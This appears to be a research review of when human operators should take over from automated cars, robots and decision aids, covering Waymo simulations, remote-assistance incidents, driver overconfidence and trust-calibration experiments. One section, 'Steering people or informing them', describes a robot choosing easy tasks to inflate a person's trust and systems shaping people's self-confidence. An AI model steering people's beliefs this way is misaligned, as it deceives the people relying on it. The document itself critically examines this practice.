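Suppose a Waymo car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so she takes over and speeds up again. In the first simulation, the Waymo car keeps slowing and the car behind hits it, because the recorded driver had no reason to brake. The second simulation lets that driver brake.

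In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with operators on board and were involved in 19 contacts, most of them minor. According to simulations, there would have been 27 more contacts without the operators' takeovers, and two of the 19 would have been somewhat worse. By this estimate, the operators prevented 27 of 46 contacts. In one simulated case at night, the software stopped the Waymo car in its lane, and a car coming the wrong way hit it at 29 miles per hour.

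Schwall and colleagues also report that more than 99.9% of takeovers prevented no contact. Since the remaining takeovers numbered 29, operators must have taken over more than 29,000 times, or at least once every 210 miles on average. Takeovers that prevented no contact may still have been useful, because only a tiny fraction of all takeovers were for safety reasons. An operator who takes over because the car is hesitating doesn't expect a crash, and the simulation measures her contribution only in collisions, not in time saved or lost.

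The estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how other people would react. The model gives each road user a single response, although real drivers differ and are sometimes distracted. In the wrong-way case, Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. The simulation also uses the model only when the recorded paths overlap, so it could miss a collision that the car's different path would have provoked. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes predicting human reactions as critical to deciding whether a collision would have happened.

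A more recent example shows how much can depend on that prediction. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test in which an automated car was turning left across traffic at a T-junction. As an oncoming car approached, the safety operator took over, slowed down and let it pass. The test platform kept the driving software running in a virtual copy of the junction, where the automated car turned first, with gentler braking, and the oncoming car slowed to give way. The paper presents the takeover as inappropriate. But the oncoming car gave way only in the simulation. The operator had to decide without knowing whether the real driver would give way, and if the driver would have kept going, the takeover prevented a crash.

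These simulations estimate what operators contributed, but Schwall and colleagues don't report whether the operators thought each takeover had been necessary, so the results don't show whether they overrated their help. Waymo's operators were also selected for good driving records, specially trained and monitored for drowsiness, so they probably intervened better than most car owners would.

Car owners also take over from partial automation, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. Because they often do so without any request from the car, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) times the driver's first action relative to when the automation disengages. Such records can show how people take over in everyday traffic, but without a simulation they can't show whether the car would have handled the situation without the driver.

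### Helping robotaxis from a distance

Staff in a distant office may help a driverless car in two ways. In remote assistance, they answer questions the software sends or suggest a path, and the software continues to drive. In remote driving, a form of teleoperation, they steer and brake the car themselves.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of automated vehicles how often their remote staff intervened. All seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). They did describe what their staff could do. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's remote staff could only advise its trucks, not drive them. All the other companies except Tesla gave similar answers.

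According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Each week the fleet provided more than 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles. Even if every agent on duty had been constantly busy, they would have averaged less than two minutes per ride. The actual average must be lower, since some of them also deal with collisions and towing.

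In its letter to Markey, Waymo added that its software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. The software sometimes requests advice even when it could confidently proceed. A count of requests would therefore overstate how much the cars need people. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by 2026, after its software got better at going around them. These shares don't show whether the total number of interactions fell, but they suggest that beliefs about where a car needs help can quickly become outdated.

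Remote advice can also make things worse. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote agent in Michigan, who answered "No". It then drove past the bus, but nobody was hurt. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

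The agent seems to have turned the car's correct decision to wait into an illegal one. But the car might not have kept waiting without the agent's answer, because other Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses in Austin, and the company had already recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update their software. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but it did not reject the agent's answer.

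### Crashes during remote driving

Tesla allows its staff to drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort, from a standstill and at up to 10 miles per hour. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes that happened during remote driving, among 22 that Tesla had reported to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

| Date | Why the car needed help | What the remote driver hit | Speed |
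|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Software would not move forward | Metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Safety monitor in the car asked for navigation help | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Car had stopped on a dead-end road | Hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

By November 2026, Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, and five of them involved remote driving, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's blog post based on NHTSA files. Three of the five happened after January 22, 2026, when Tesla began to remove safety monitors from its cars. Its driverless cars covered nearly two million miles through September.

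Remote drivers were therefore at the controls in about 12% of the reported crashes, but they probably drove a far smaller share of the miles. Even if they had driven 1% of the miles, their crash rate per mile would have been about 13 times the software's. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because remote drivers took over where the software couldn't continue. In at least four of the five crashes, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed on its own. The fair comparison is with leaving the car where it was until someone came to move it, which might have blocked a road for half an hour but would have avoided crashes such as the one into a tree stump.

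Crash reports also leave out the remote interventions that went well, so Electrek's remark that every intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't show how often interventions fail. Five crashes would be a poor record for such low speeds if there were 500 rescues, but a good one if there were 50,000. Tesla hasn't disclosed how often its staff drive remotely.

These records also can't be used to compare Tesla's remote drivers with Waymo's agents. Motorhead found no crash during remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox. But Waymo says it has never used remote driving on the road, so we can't tell from the lack of crashes how well its agents would drive. A person's role can also be easy to miss in the reports. In two of Tesla's five cases, the written description mentioned a remote operator but the field for the type of driver did not.

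A bill that Senator Markey introduced in January 2026 would require companies to report their automated vehicles' mileage and unplanned stops, according to his office. This would help people compare crash rates, but they would still need the number of remote interventions to judge how well the interventions work. Some companies already have better data. May Mobility told Markey that it looks for remote sessions its staff could have handled better and recreates them in simulation for training. The same simulations could show what would have happened without remote help.

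### How drivers rate themselves and their cars

Surveys can measure beliefs that driving logs don't record. In *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?* (1981), Ola Svenson asked 161 students in the United States and Sweden to compare their driving with that of the others in their group. Among the Americans, 93% put themselves in the more skillful half and 88% in the safer half. The Swedish figures were 69% and 77%. Only half of a group can be in its more skillful half, so at least 43% of the Americans overrated their relative skill.

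*We Are All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study with 1,203 people. Most again rated themselves above average in both skill and safety, and the result held across three response scales. This may be partly because people disagree about what good driving is. Someone who never speeds and someone who parks perfectly could each be the better driver by their own standard. There is less room to disagree about what safe driving is, but people overrated their safety too.

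Drivers' opinions of their own skill affect how safe they want automated cars to be. In *Safer Than the Average Human Driver (Who Is Less Safe Than Me)?* (2019), Michael Nees asked American drivers how safely they drove and how safe a self-driving car would have to be. Most considered themselves safer than average, and most wanted the car to be safer than they thought they were before they would feel reasonably safe riding in it, buy one or allow it on public roads.

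Suppose a car drives more safely than 60% of drivers. A driver of median safety would be safer in the car, but if she believes she is safer than 80% of drivers, she will refuse it. She is applying the takeover rule correctly to a wrong belief about herself. That belief doesn't explain why she would want the car to be even safer than she thinks she is. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) attributes such demands both to people's inflated view of their own driving and to an aversion to algorithms.

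People who regularly use partial driving automation often overestimate how autonomous it is. In *Habits, Attitudes, and Expectations of Regular Users of Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2022), Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed about 600 of them for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, as did 42% of users of Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three systems required constant driver supervision.

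The survey left out owners who disliked the systems and switched them off, so it probably overstates how much owners in general trusted them. It also measured comfort rather than how often respondents expected the systems to fail, and some who said they were comfortable may still have watched the road. The systems have changed since 2022, but treating any of the three as self-driving was a mistake at the time.

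The surveys questioned different samples, but one driver can easily make both errors, believing that she drives better than most people and that her car hardly needs watching. In an invented example, she thinks she would handle 998 of 1,000 hazards and her car 995, while the true figures are 990 and 950. She is right that she is better than the car, but she thinks the gap is 3 hazards per 1,000 when it is 40. If taking over does as much harm as failing to handle 10 more hazards per 1,000, she will leave the car in control when she should be driving.

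A driver's skill in ordinary driving may also be a poor guide to how well she would intervene when the car's automation fails. *Shared control impairs cognitive control* (Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that imitated some aspects of partial automation. People had to stop an action while sharing control with an AI that often, but not always, stopped it for them. They stopped significantly more slowly than when they had sole control, even when the AI did nothing. This was a laboratory task, not real driving, but it suggests that a driver's ability to intervene should be measured while she is supervising the car. If she judges it from years of driving without automation, she may overestimate how quickly she can stop.

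### Blame for not taking over

Outsiders seem to make little allowance for this difficulty. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) gave 250 people descriptions of a crash. The car had driven itself for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over, and it crashed when she failed to. The driver was paying attention in some versions, while in others she was reading news on the car's screen, choosing a podcast or daydreaming.

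On a scale from 0 to 100, participants held the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than its manufacturer. They recognized that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to prevent the crash, but this didn't significantly reduce how responsible they held her. They also blamed her about as much when her mind had wandered as when she had chosen to do something else. The question covered responsibility in a broad sense, so some participants may have meant that she had a duty to pay attention, whether or not she could have prevented the crash at the last second.

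In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found that observers blamed people more for an AI's mistakes if those people could in theory have taken control, even when they lacked the time or ability to do so. People still wanted a manual mode, even when the AI was more efficient and adding the mode cost extra. An operator who expects to be blamed for leaving a robot alone may therefore take over to protect herself, even if she believes the robot would manage.

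*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a workplace case of such blame, from a cheese factory in Israel whose control room handled 30 milk containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and indicates that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk, which costs 5,040 shekels on average. He can instead walk over, climb a ladder and look inside, but if the container is empty, the 15-minute delay costs 750 shekels.

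The sensors give about 3,900 alerts a month, and only one is false. Operators estimated that they could correctly remember whether a container was empty about nine times in ten. Even when an operator remembers a container as full and the sensor says it is empty, the sensor is right 99.8% of the time. Flushing the container then costs an average of about 11 shekels in ruined milk, while checking it costs almost 750 in delays. Checking would be worthwhile only if the evidence for "full" were nearly 580 to one, and the operator's memory provides only nine to one. The operator does best by obeying every alert, so the optimal unique share is zero.

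Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five people at the factory: a control room operator, his shift supervisor, a production line worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer.

| Incident | Loss (shekels) | The operator's view | The other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator obeys a false alert; the container had been filled half an hour earlier | 10,000 | Mostly correct, low responsibility | Wrong, full or nearly full responsibility |
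| Operator obeys a false alert; the container had been filled hours earlier | 2,000 | Mostly correct, low responsibility | Three assign partial responsibility, the production worker full |
| Operator doubts a correct alert and checks the container | 750 | Correct | Most approve, but three still hold him responsible for the delay |

The managers assigned much more responsibility than the calculation did, and mostly approved of the one action that was a mistake by that calculation. This resembles the gap between actors and observers in Douer and Meyer's laboratory work. Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal because they come from only five people. The operator also had an obvious interest in excusing someone with the same job, and the managers may have been describing that person's duties rather than how much he contributed to the outcome.

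The supervisor had one good argument, which was that the operator should have called him in the first incident, because he had filled the container himself and was out of the room when the alert came. A full container lasts four hours on average, so a clear memory of filling it half an hour earlier is much better evidence than odds of nine to one. But the operator didn't have that memory and had no sign that this alert was unusual. To catch such cases, he would have had to call before every flush, or 144 times a day, to prevent one mistake a month.

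### Rail signalers who use automation every day

Most experiments on trust involve people who are new to the machine. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) instead observed 21 British rail signalers who had all used a system called Automated Route Setting for at least five years. The system sets the tracks for each train according to the timetable and decides which late trains should go first. Signalers watch it and can set a route themselves before it does, block it from part of the track or switch it off.

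A researcher watched each signaler for 90 minutes at the same time of day and recorded what he was doing every five seconds. Signalers spent an average of 9% of their time intervening, but individuals ranged from 1% to 19%. Differences between workstations explained part of this range, but signalers also differed widely at the same workstation, with nearly the same trains to handle. One man, observed twice at a workstation that was running smoothly both times, intervened much more on one day than on the other. Despite their long experience, these signalers did not agree on when the system needed help.

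Balfe and colleagues compared the eight signalers who intervened least for their workstation with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened less were more likely to say that they trusted the system, understood how it worked and knew why it made its decisions. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how competent they thought it was. Signalers who monitored the system more did not report significantly less trust in it, although the researchers had expected them to.

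This supports the idea that trust affects reliance outside the laboratory, but the comparison involved only 13 people. Seven of the 19 questionnaire statements showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about one, but these results aren't independent because people who agree with one statement about trust tend to agree with the others. It is also unclear whether signalers who understand the system see less need to intervene, or whether those who leave it alone learn more about how it behaves, which may happen because it gives no advance notice of the routes it sets.

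Balfe and colleagues describe the interventions as disuse of the automation, but some may have been good decisions. Signalers had to do a few tasks that the system couldn't, and they may have known about delays that weren't in its timetable. The study didn't measure whether trains ran later when signalers intervened more, so it can't show whose interventions helped.

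## Experiments that try to correct operators' beliefs

Experiments that try to correct operators' beliefs can help explain why some operators intervene much more than others, which watching signalers at work could not. If operators leave a robot alone more after learning how often it succeeds, then not knowing its success rate was probably one reason they took over. But a remedy can also work without addressing the cause, since a blunt enough warning might stop an operator from taking over whatever she believes. It therefore matters whether a remedy improved operators' beliefs, their reliance on the robot, or the joint performance of operator and robot.

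### Feedback on results

If people misjudge a machine because they can't see its mistakes, telling them the right answer each time should align their trust with its performance. Holland and Neyedli (2025) tested this with 80 online participants in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*. With help from an automated assistant, participants judged whether images were more orange or more blue. The task was nearly the same as in the experiment by Holland and colleagues, but participants learned the right answer after each image. As before, the assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 images for one group and fell by the same steps for the other.

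Participants rated their trust and self-confidence every ten images, and neither rating changed with the assistant's reliability. Trust was higher throughout in the group that began with the perfect assistant. In the last block, that group's assistant was right half the time and the other group's was always right, but the first group apparently still trusted its assistant more. One sentence in the discussion says that trust fell in both groups, but the results and abstract report no change. The sentence may refer to an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, in which trust did fall in both groups.

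Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilized trust. However, trust had also stayed flat when Holland and colleagues gave no feedback, so the feedback may have had no effect. The analysis could also have missed real changes because it appears, from its degrees of freedom, to have treated each person's six blocks as if they came from six different people. This counts lasting differences between people as noise, which makes changes within each person harder to detect. The steps of 10 percentage points may also have been too gradual to notice, since the review *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* reports that people are more sensitive to moderate or larger differences in reliability.

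Participants' accuracy followed the assistant's reliability, but this doesn't show that they noticed the changes in reliability, because someone who accepted every recommendation would also have gone from 50% correct to 100%. Wiczorek and Meyer's study is clearer evidence that feedback can improve reliance without changing ratings of trust. With feedback, its students used the strong aid better but didn't trust it more.

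Other experiments try to correct people's confidence in themselves. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) compared feedback, a thinking exercise and a betting exercise among people making decisions with an AI's help. Feedback and the thinking exercise brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but betting did not do so reliably. The people who received no correction had the least accurate confidence, yet were the most likely to consider it appropriate. Asking operators whether training has improved their judgment may therefore give the wrong answer.

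### Watching the robot work alone

Feedback on a takeover still doesn't show an operator what the robot would have done. She can learn that by watching it work alone, though this teaches her nothing about her own driving. The CSIRO operators said that watching had raised their opinion of the robots. Robinson and colleagues add that the change came faster when the robots ran courses the operators had completed themselves, and one operator suggested using such runs to introduce new operators to the system. The trials had no comparison group that did not watch, so they can't separate the effect of watching from that of growing experience.

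### Robots that forecast their own success

A robot that can simulate a task in advance might help an operator decide what to do at a particular gap, which even an accurate overall success rate can't do. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, had 155 online participants guide a simulated robot across a grid containing obstacles, debris and craters. Participants could drive the robot themselves or let it drive, switch between the two at any time, or abort the run. Each run was worth 5 points. Participants lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand, so 30 moves by hand lost them as many points as aborting.

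Before some runs, the robot's software simulated the route 100 times. It weighed the gains in the simulations that ended well against the losses in those that ended badly, and turned the result into one of five phrases, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. For some participants, the software picked the phrase at random instead.

With accurate forecasts, fewer runs ended in a crater than with no forecast, but participants also aborted more runs. Aborting could be sensible, because it kept 2 points, while a run left entirely to the robot was worth 5 points multiplied by its chance of success. Aborting was therefore the better of these two options whenever that chance was below 40%. The effect on outcomes was modest. Conlon and colleagues report a strength of association of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test statistic implies about 0.15.

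Accurate forecasts hardly changed trust in the robot. Participants rated its capability and reliability slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The same ratings rose a great deal when the robot drove well instead of moving at random half the time, so they were sensitive to large changes. Participants did drive more themselves after a "bad" or "very bad" forecast. The forecasts seem to have worked by showing people which runs were difficult, without changing their general opinion of the robot. This suggests that poor resolution had caused some of their mistakes.

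Participants also tended to follow the forecasts when these were random. They trusted the forecasts instead of judging the robot themselves, so a robot that forecasts badly could lead them into craters. Jiang and colleagues cite this line of research as finding that novices ignored the robot's stated confidence. However, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* does not compare novices with experts, and its participants relied too much on the robot's forecasts.

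A larger experiment, reported in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), had a similar result. In it, 255 online supervisors approved or canceled deliveries by a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a pursuer. They lost much more for approving a delivery that failed than for canceling one. Supervisors who saw two reports, one on the likely outcome and one on the quality of the vehicle's planning, did significantly better than the other groups, but their trust rose only slightly.

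A machine's stated confidence can also affect people's confidence in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's self-confidence moved toward the confidence an AI displayed, whether or not their own answers were accurate. Immediate feedback on those answers weakened this effect. An operator whose robot displays high confidence might likewise become more confident in her own driving without good reason.

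A forecast made before a mission also goes out of date when rocks fall or a sensor gets dirty. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) have the robot use a surprise index to compare what it observes with what it predicted. The index adds up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. In an invented example, a robot has a 60% chance of being on schedule at some point, a 30% chance of being slightly late and a 10% chance of being very late. The index is 0.10 if the robot is slightly late and 0, which indicates the greatest surprise, if it is very late. When the index falls below a set threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task again and updates its forecast.

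Conlon and colleagues tested this method, which avoids constant recalculation, in simulation and on a real robot. Their only evidence on people comes from a small demonstration. In a later project, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, 21 people worked with a live robot that updated its forecasts, but the project's description includes no results.

### Prompts when a choice looks wrong

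Forecasts help only if people act on them, and Okamura and Yamada tested what happens when people don't. Participants used a simulated drone to look for potholes, and at each checkpoint they chose between the drone's automatic inspection and checking the picture themselves. In good weather the automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. When a thunderstorm began, its accuracy fell to 50%, while people who checked the pictures themselves were still right more than 80% of the time. An indicator on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout.

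The software classified a participant as over-trusting if she chose automatic inspection in the storm and had also done so at one of the previous two checkpoints. It then showed or played a prompt that differed between groups. The written prompt read "This choice might not be a good idea."

| Prompt | People | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, storm | Correct, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
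| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a prompt, people barely changed their behavior, even though they could see the storm and the drone's lower reliability. A lack of information therefore can't fully explain their over-reliance, and habit or inattention is more likely. Okamura and Yamada suggest that people noticed the indicator but didn't work out what it meant for their choice.

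The written message worked best and significantly improved detection sensitivity compared with no prompt. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups, but each person's storm score came from only six checkpoints, so chance could have affected it a lot. The message's 12-point gain in accuracy is about what one would expect from the extra manual checks. Checking everything by hand would have produced about 86% correct answers, so the message recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by not doing so.

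The experiment is weaker evidence about beliefs, because Okamura and Yamada inferred trust from people's choices and never asked about it. People may have obeyed the message while thinking as highly of the drone as before. The results also leave out 78 of the 194 people who started, because they steered their drones far from the checkpoints and ran out of time. That left between 18 and 29 people per group, and the groups may not be comparable if some prompts made flying harder.

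*Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) analyzed drone-simulator data from 96 people who received prompts and 96 who did not. The prompts appeared only when the software detected over-trust, and in the fitted model they reduced it. Nobody received a prompt for under-trust, the error behind needless takeovers. The model also predicted over-trust one step ahead, identifying 72% of cases with no false alarms. A system could therefore prompt the operator before a bad choice, provided that it knows whether the person or the machine is better at that moment. The researchers knew this in the simulator, where they controlled the weather, but in a tunnel there may be nobody who knows.

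### Explanations

An explanation could show an operator whether a halted robot is replanning or has run out of options. If operators take over because they can't interpret what the robot is doing, explanations should improve their judgment. Most of the evidence for explanations comes from other kinds of AI. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), people predicted a classifier's output, some of them with explanations based on similar cases. The explanations lowered average confidence from 4.89 to 4.75 on a 7-point scale, and people who saw them were more often right at any given level of confidence. Both effects were small, but the explanations didn't simply persuade people to trust the machine.

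Many studies of explanations can't detect such an improvement because, like Rehman's survey, they ask people whether their trust is appropriate and don't measure how the system performs. Others test whether an explanation restores trust after a failure. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) describes a review by Esterwood and Robert, according to which explanations are less effective at restoring trust when the failure was severe. Lower trust may be correct after such a failure.

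### A machine that asks for help and adapts to the answer

Robots that ask for help relieve the operator of having to spot the problem, which most of the participants in the tunnel simulation wanted. Asking helps only if the machine can tell when it is likely to fail. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, built a system that asks for help and adjusts its requests to the person. They tested it on an image classifier that was right 80% of the time. In the first of two rounds, it worked as follows:

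1. The classifier labels a picture, and the system calculates its confidence in the label.
2. If the confidence is below a threshold, initially 50%, the machine asks for help. Otherwise it reports that it needs none.
3. The person has five seconds to decide whether to label the picture herself. She can ignore a request or step in without one.
4. If she ignores a request, the threshold falls by 5 points. If she steps in unasked, it rises by 5 points.
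5. She sees the machine's label and confidence, and rates her trust in it.

In the second round, one neural network estimated the person's trust from the machine's accuracy, the machine's confidence, and her past responses to its requests. The estimate was typically off by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Another network used that estimate and the machine's confidence to predict whether she would help, and the system based its requests on the prediction.

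Eight people took part in each round, and each used two versions of the system. One version used the classifier's probability for its chosen label as the confidence score, which is often too high when the label is wrong. The other used a separate network trained to recognize the classifier's mistakes. The table gives first-round averages for 50 pictures, about 10 of which the classifier mislabeled.

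| | Classifier's own probability | Trained confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors the person let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Needless takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Correct labels from the team | 90% | 95% |

Better requests roughly halved both kinds of mistake, so people had been choosing badly partly because they couldn't tell when the machine was likely to be wrong. The second round also showed significant improvements. Both versions adapted to the person, so the experiment shows the value of accurate self-assessment but not whether estimating trust added anything. The participants were engineers and scientists at the laboratory that built the system. They also saw the machine's label after every picture, even when they had taken over, whereas a robot operator who takes over can't see what the robot would have done.

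The first-round rule could even reinforce an operator's errors, because the machine adapts to her habits without correcting them. If she wrongly ignores three requests, the threshold falls to 35%, and the machine won't ask for help the next time its confidence is 40%. If a nervous operator steps in three times unasked, the threshold rises to 65%, and the machine starts asking for help on tasks it would probably manage.

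### Steering people or informing them

A system that estimates what a person believes can use the estimate to change her behavior without improving her understanding. Warmsley and colleagues describe a table-clearing robot, built by Chen and colleagues, that learned to pick up low-risk objects while a person's trust was low and riskier ones once trust was high. The successes she sees are real, but the robot chose easy ones, so they tell her little about how it handles a wine glass. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) studies shaping people's self-confidence to improve the joint performance of person and AI. A system with that goal might do best by making a capable person doubt herself.

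Warmsley and colleagues reply that they don't aim merely to inflate trust, and that the increase they found was a byproduct of better requests for help. People trusted the version with trained confidence about 34% more in the first round and 52% more in the second, although both versions labeled pictures equally well. The higher ratings were justified if people were rating whether they could depend on the machine to ask for help when it needed it, but not if they were rating its accuracy.

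Another reply is that every interface has to select what it shows, since an operator with four robots can't read everything. Warmsley and colleagues mention a system by Fukuchi and Yamada that interrupts people less by showing the machine's confidence only when this is likely to improve reliance. Selecting what to show is easier to defend if the message is true and would still work on someone who knew why she was seeing it. An accurate warning about a steep slope meets both conditions. The table-clearing robot's strategy would work less well on someone who knew about it, because she would give the robot's early successes less weight.

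Webb and Hunt propose a broader scheme for managing trust during a mission. The system would estimate people's trust from their behavior, sometimes supplemented by measures such as heart rate or gaze, and compare it with the trust the next task requires. If trust were too low, the robot could try to raise it, for example with an explanation or an apology. If trust were too high, the system could warn people of the robot's limits. It could also give them more control, so that the task required less trust, without having to change their beliefs. Webb and Hunt want people to keep responsibility for decisions that involve moral values.

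Most of the scheme is untested. In Webb and Hunt's experiment, 22 people each worked with two mobile robots in an area of about 200 square meters. Changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. This measure might help a firefighter walking beside a robot, but it wouldn't work for an operator sitting outside the tunnel. Williams and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to data from 51 people who supervised a simulated search. The model estimates a supervisor's trust from a distance, but they did not test a controller that acts on the estimate.

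*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) simulated both the humans and the robots. Trust was highest, at 73.2 out of 100, in a scenario where the robot was unreliable and only 33.4% of tasks succeeded, and lowest, at 38.2, in the most productive scenario. If real teams behaved this way, a controller that tried to maximize trust would do harm. However, only four of the model's eight relationships between trust and its causes fell within the range found in earlier research, so the simulation is better for illustrating this danger than for predicting how often it occurs.

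### A protocol for measuring calibration

To find out whether a remedy corrects an operator's beliefs, researchers must first measure how wrong those beliefs are. They could do this by extending the replay method of Jiang and colleagues. The operator would watch 40 simulator recordings, each stopped when the robot slows down or halts. In most of them, the robot should be about to recover by itself, as a good robot usually would. For each recording, she would estimate the chance that the robot will get through alone within two minutes and the chance that she would get it through by controlling it herself. She would also say whether to take over.

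The researchers then run each of the 40 situations twice from the same point, once with the robot alone and once with the operator driving. She has to drive in all of them, including those she would have left to the robot, so that the researchers can measure her skill even where she would not have taken over. Before seeing the robot's solo runs, she estimates how many more situations would end in success with her chosen takeovers than with the robot always acting alone. The numbers below are invented.

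| | Her estimate | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's successes alone, of 40 | 24 | 30 | underrates by 6 |
| Her successes by hand, of 40 | 32 | 26 | overrates by 6 |
| Successes added by her 16 takeovers | +10 | +3 | overrates by 7 |

She succeeds in 12 of her 16 takeovers and could easily count most of them as rescues. The solo runs show that the robot would have succeeded in 9 of the 16. She prevented 5 failures and caused 2, a net contribution of 3 successes. With so few cases, chance could easily shift that figure by 2 or 3 either way, so a study would need many operators or more situations per operator. Repeating the robot's solo runs would also show how much its results vary.

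The totals don't show whether an operator can tell hard situations from easy ones. The Brier score, which Israelsen and colleagues recommend for checking robots' forecasts, would help. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where success is 1 and failure is 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose the robot succeeds in 27 of 30 easy situations and 3 of 10 hard ones. An operator who always says 75% scores 0.19, while one who says 90% for the easy situations and 30% for the hard ones scores 0.12. Both are right on average, but the second operator scores better because her estimates have better resolution.

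To test feedback in the last stage, the researchers randomly assign operators to three groups. One group gets no feedback, another sees only the results of its own takeovers, and the third sees each takeover next to the robot's run without help. Everyone then judges 40 new situations. If only the third group judges its own contribution more accurately afterward, the error came from not seeing what the robot would have done. If seeing their own results is enough, operators had mainly misjudged their own driving. A fuller version would keep other robots working in the background and score the whole team, so that the score includes any loss in performance from the operator's divided attention.

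The second set of situations also shows whether more accurate beliefs change what operators do. Some operators may learn to estimate accurately how likely they and the robot are to succeed, but still take over just as often. Their takeovers would then have some other cause, such as boredom or fear of being blamed if they leave the robot alone and it fails.
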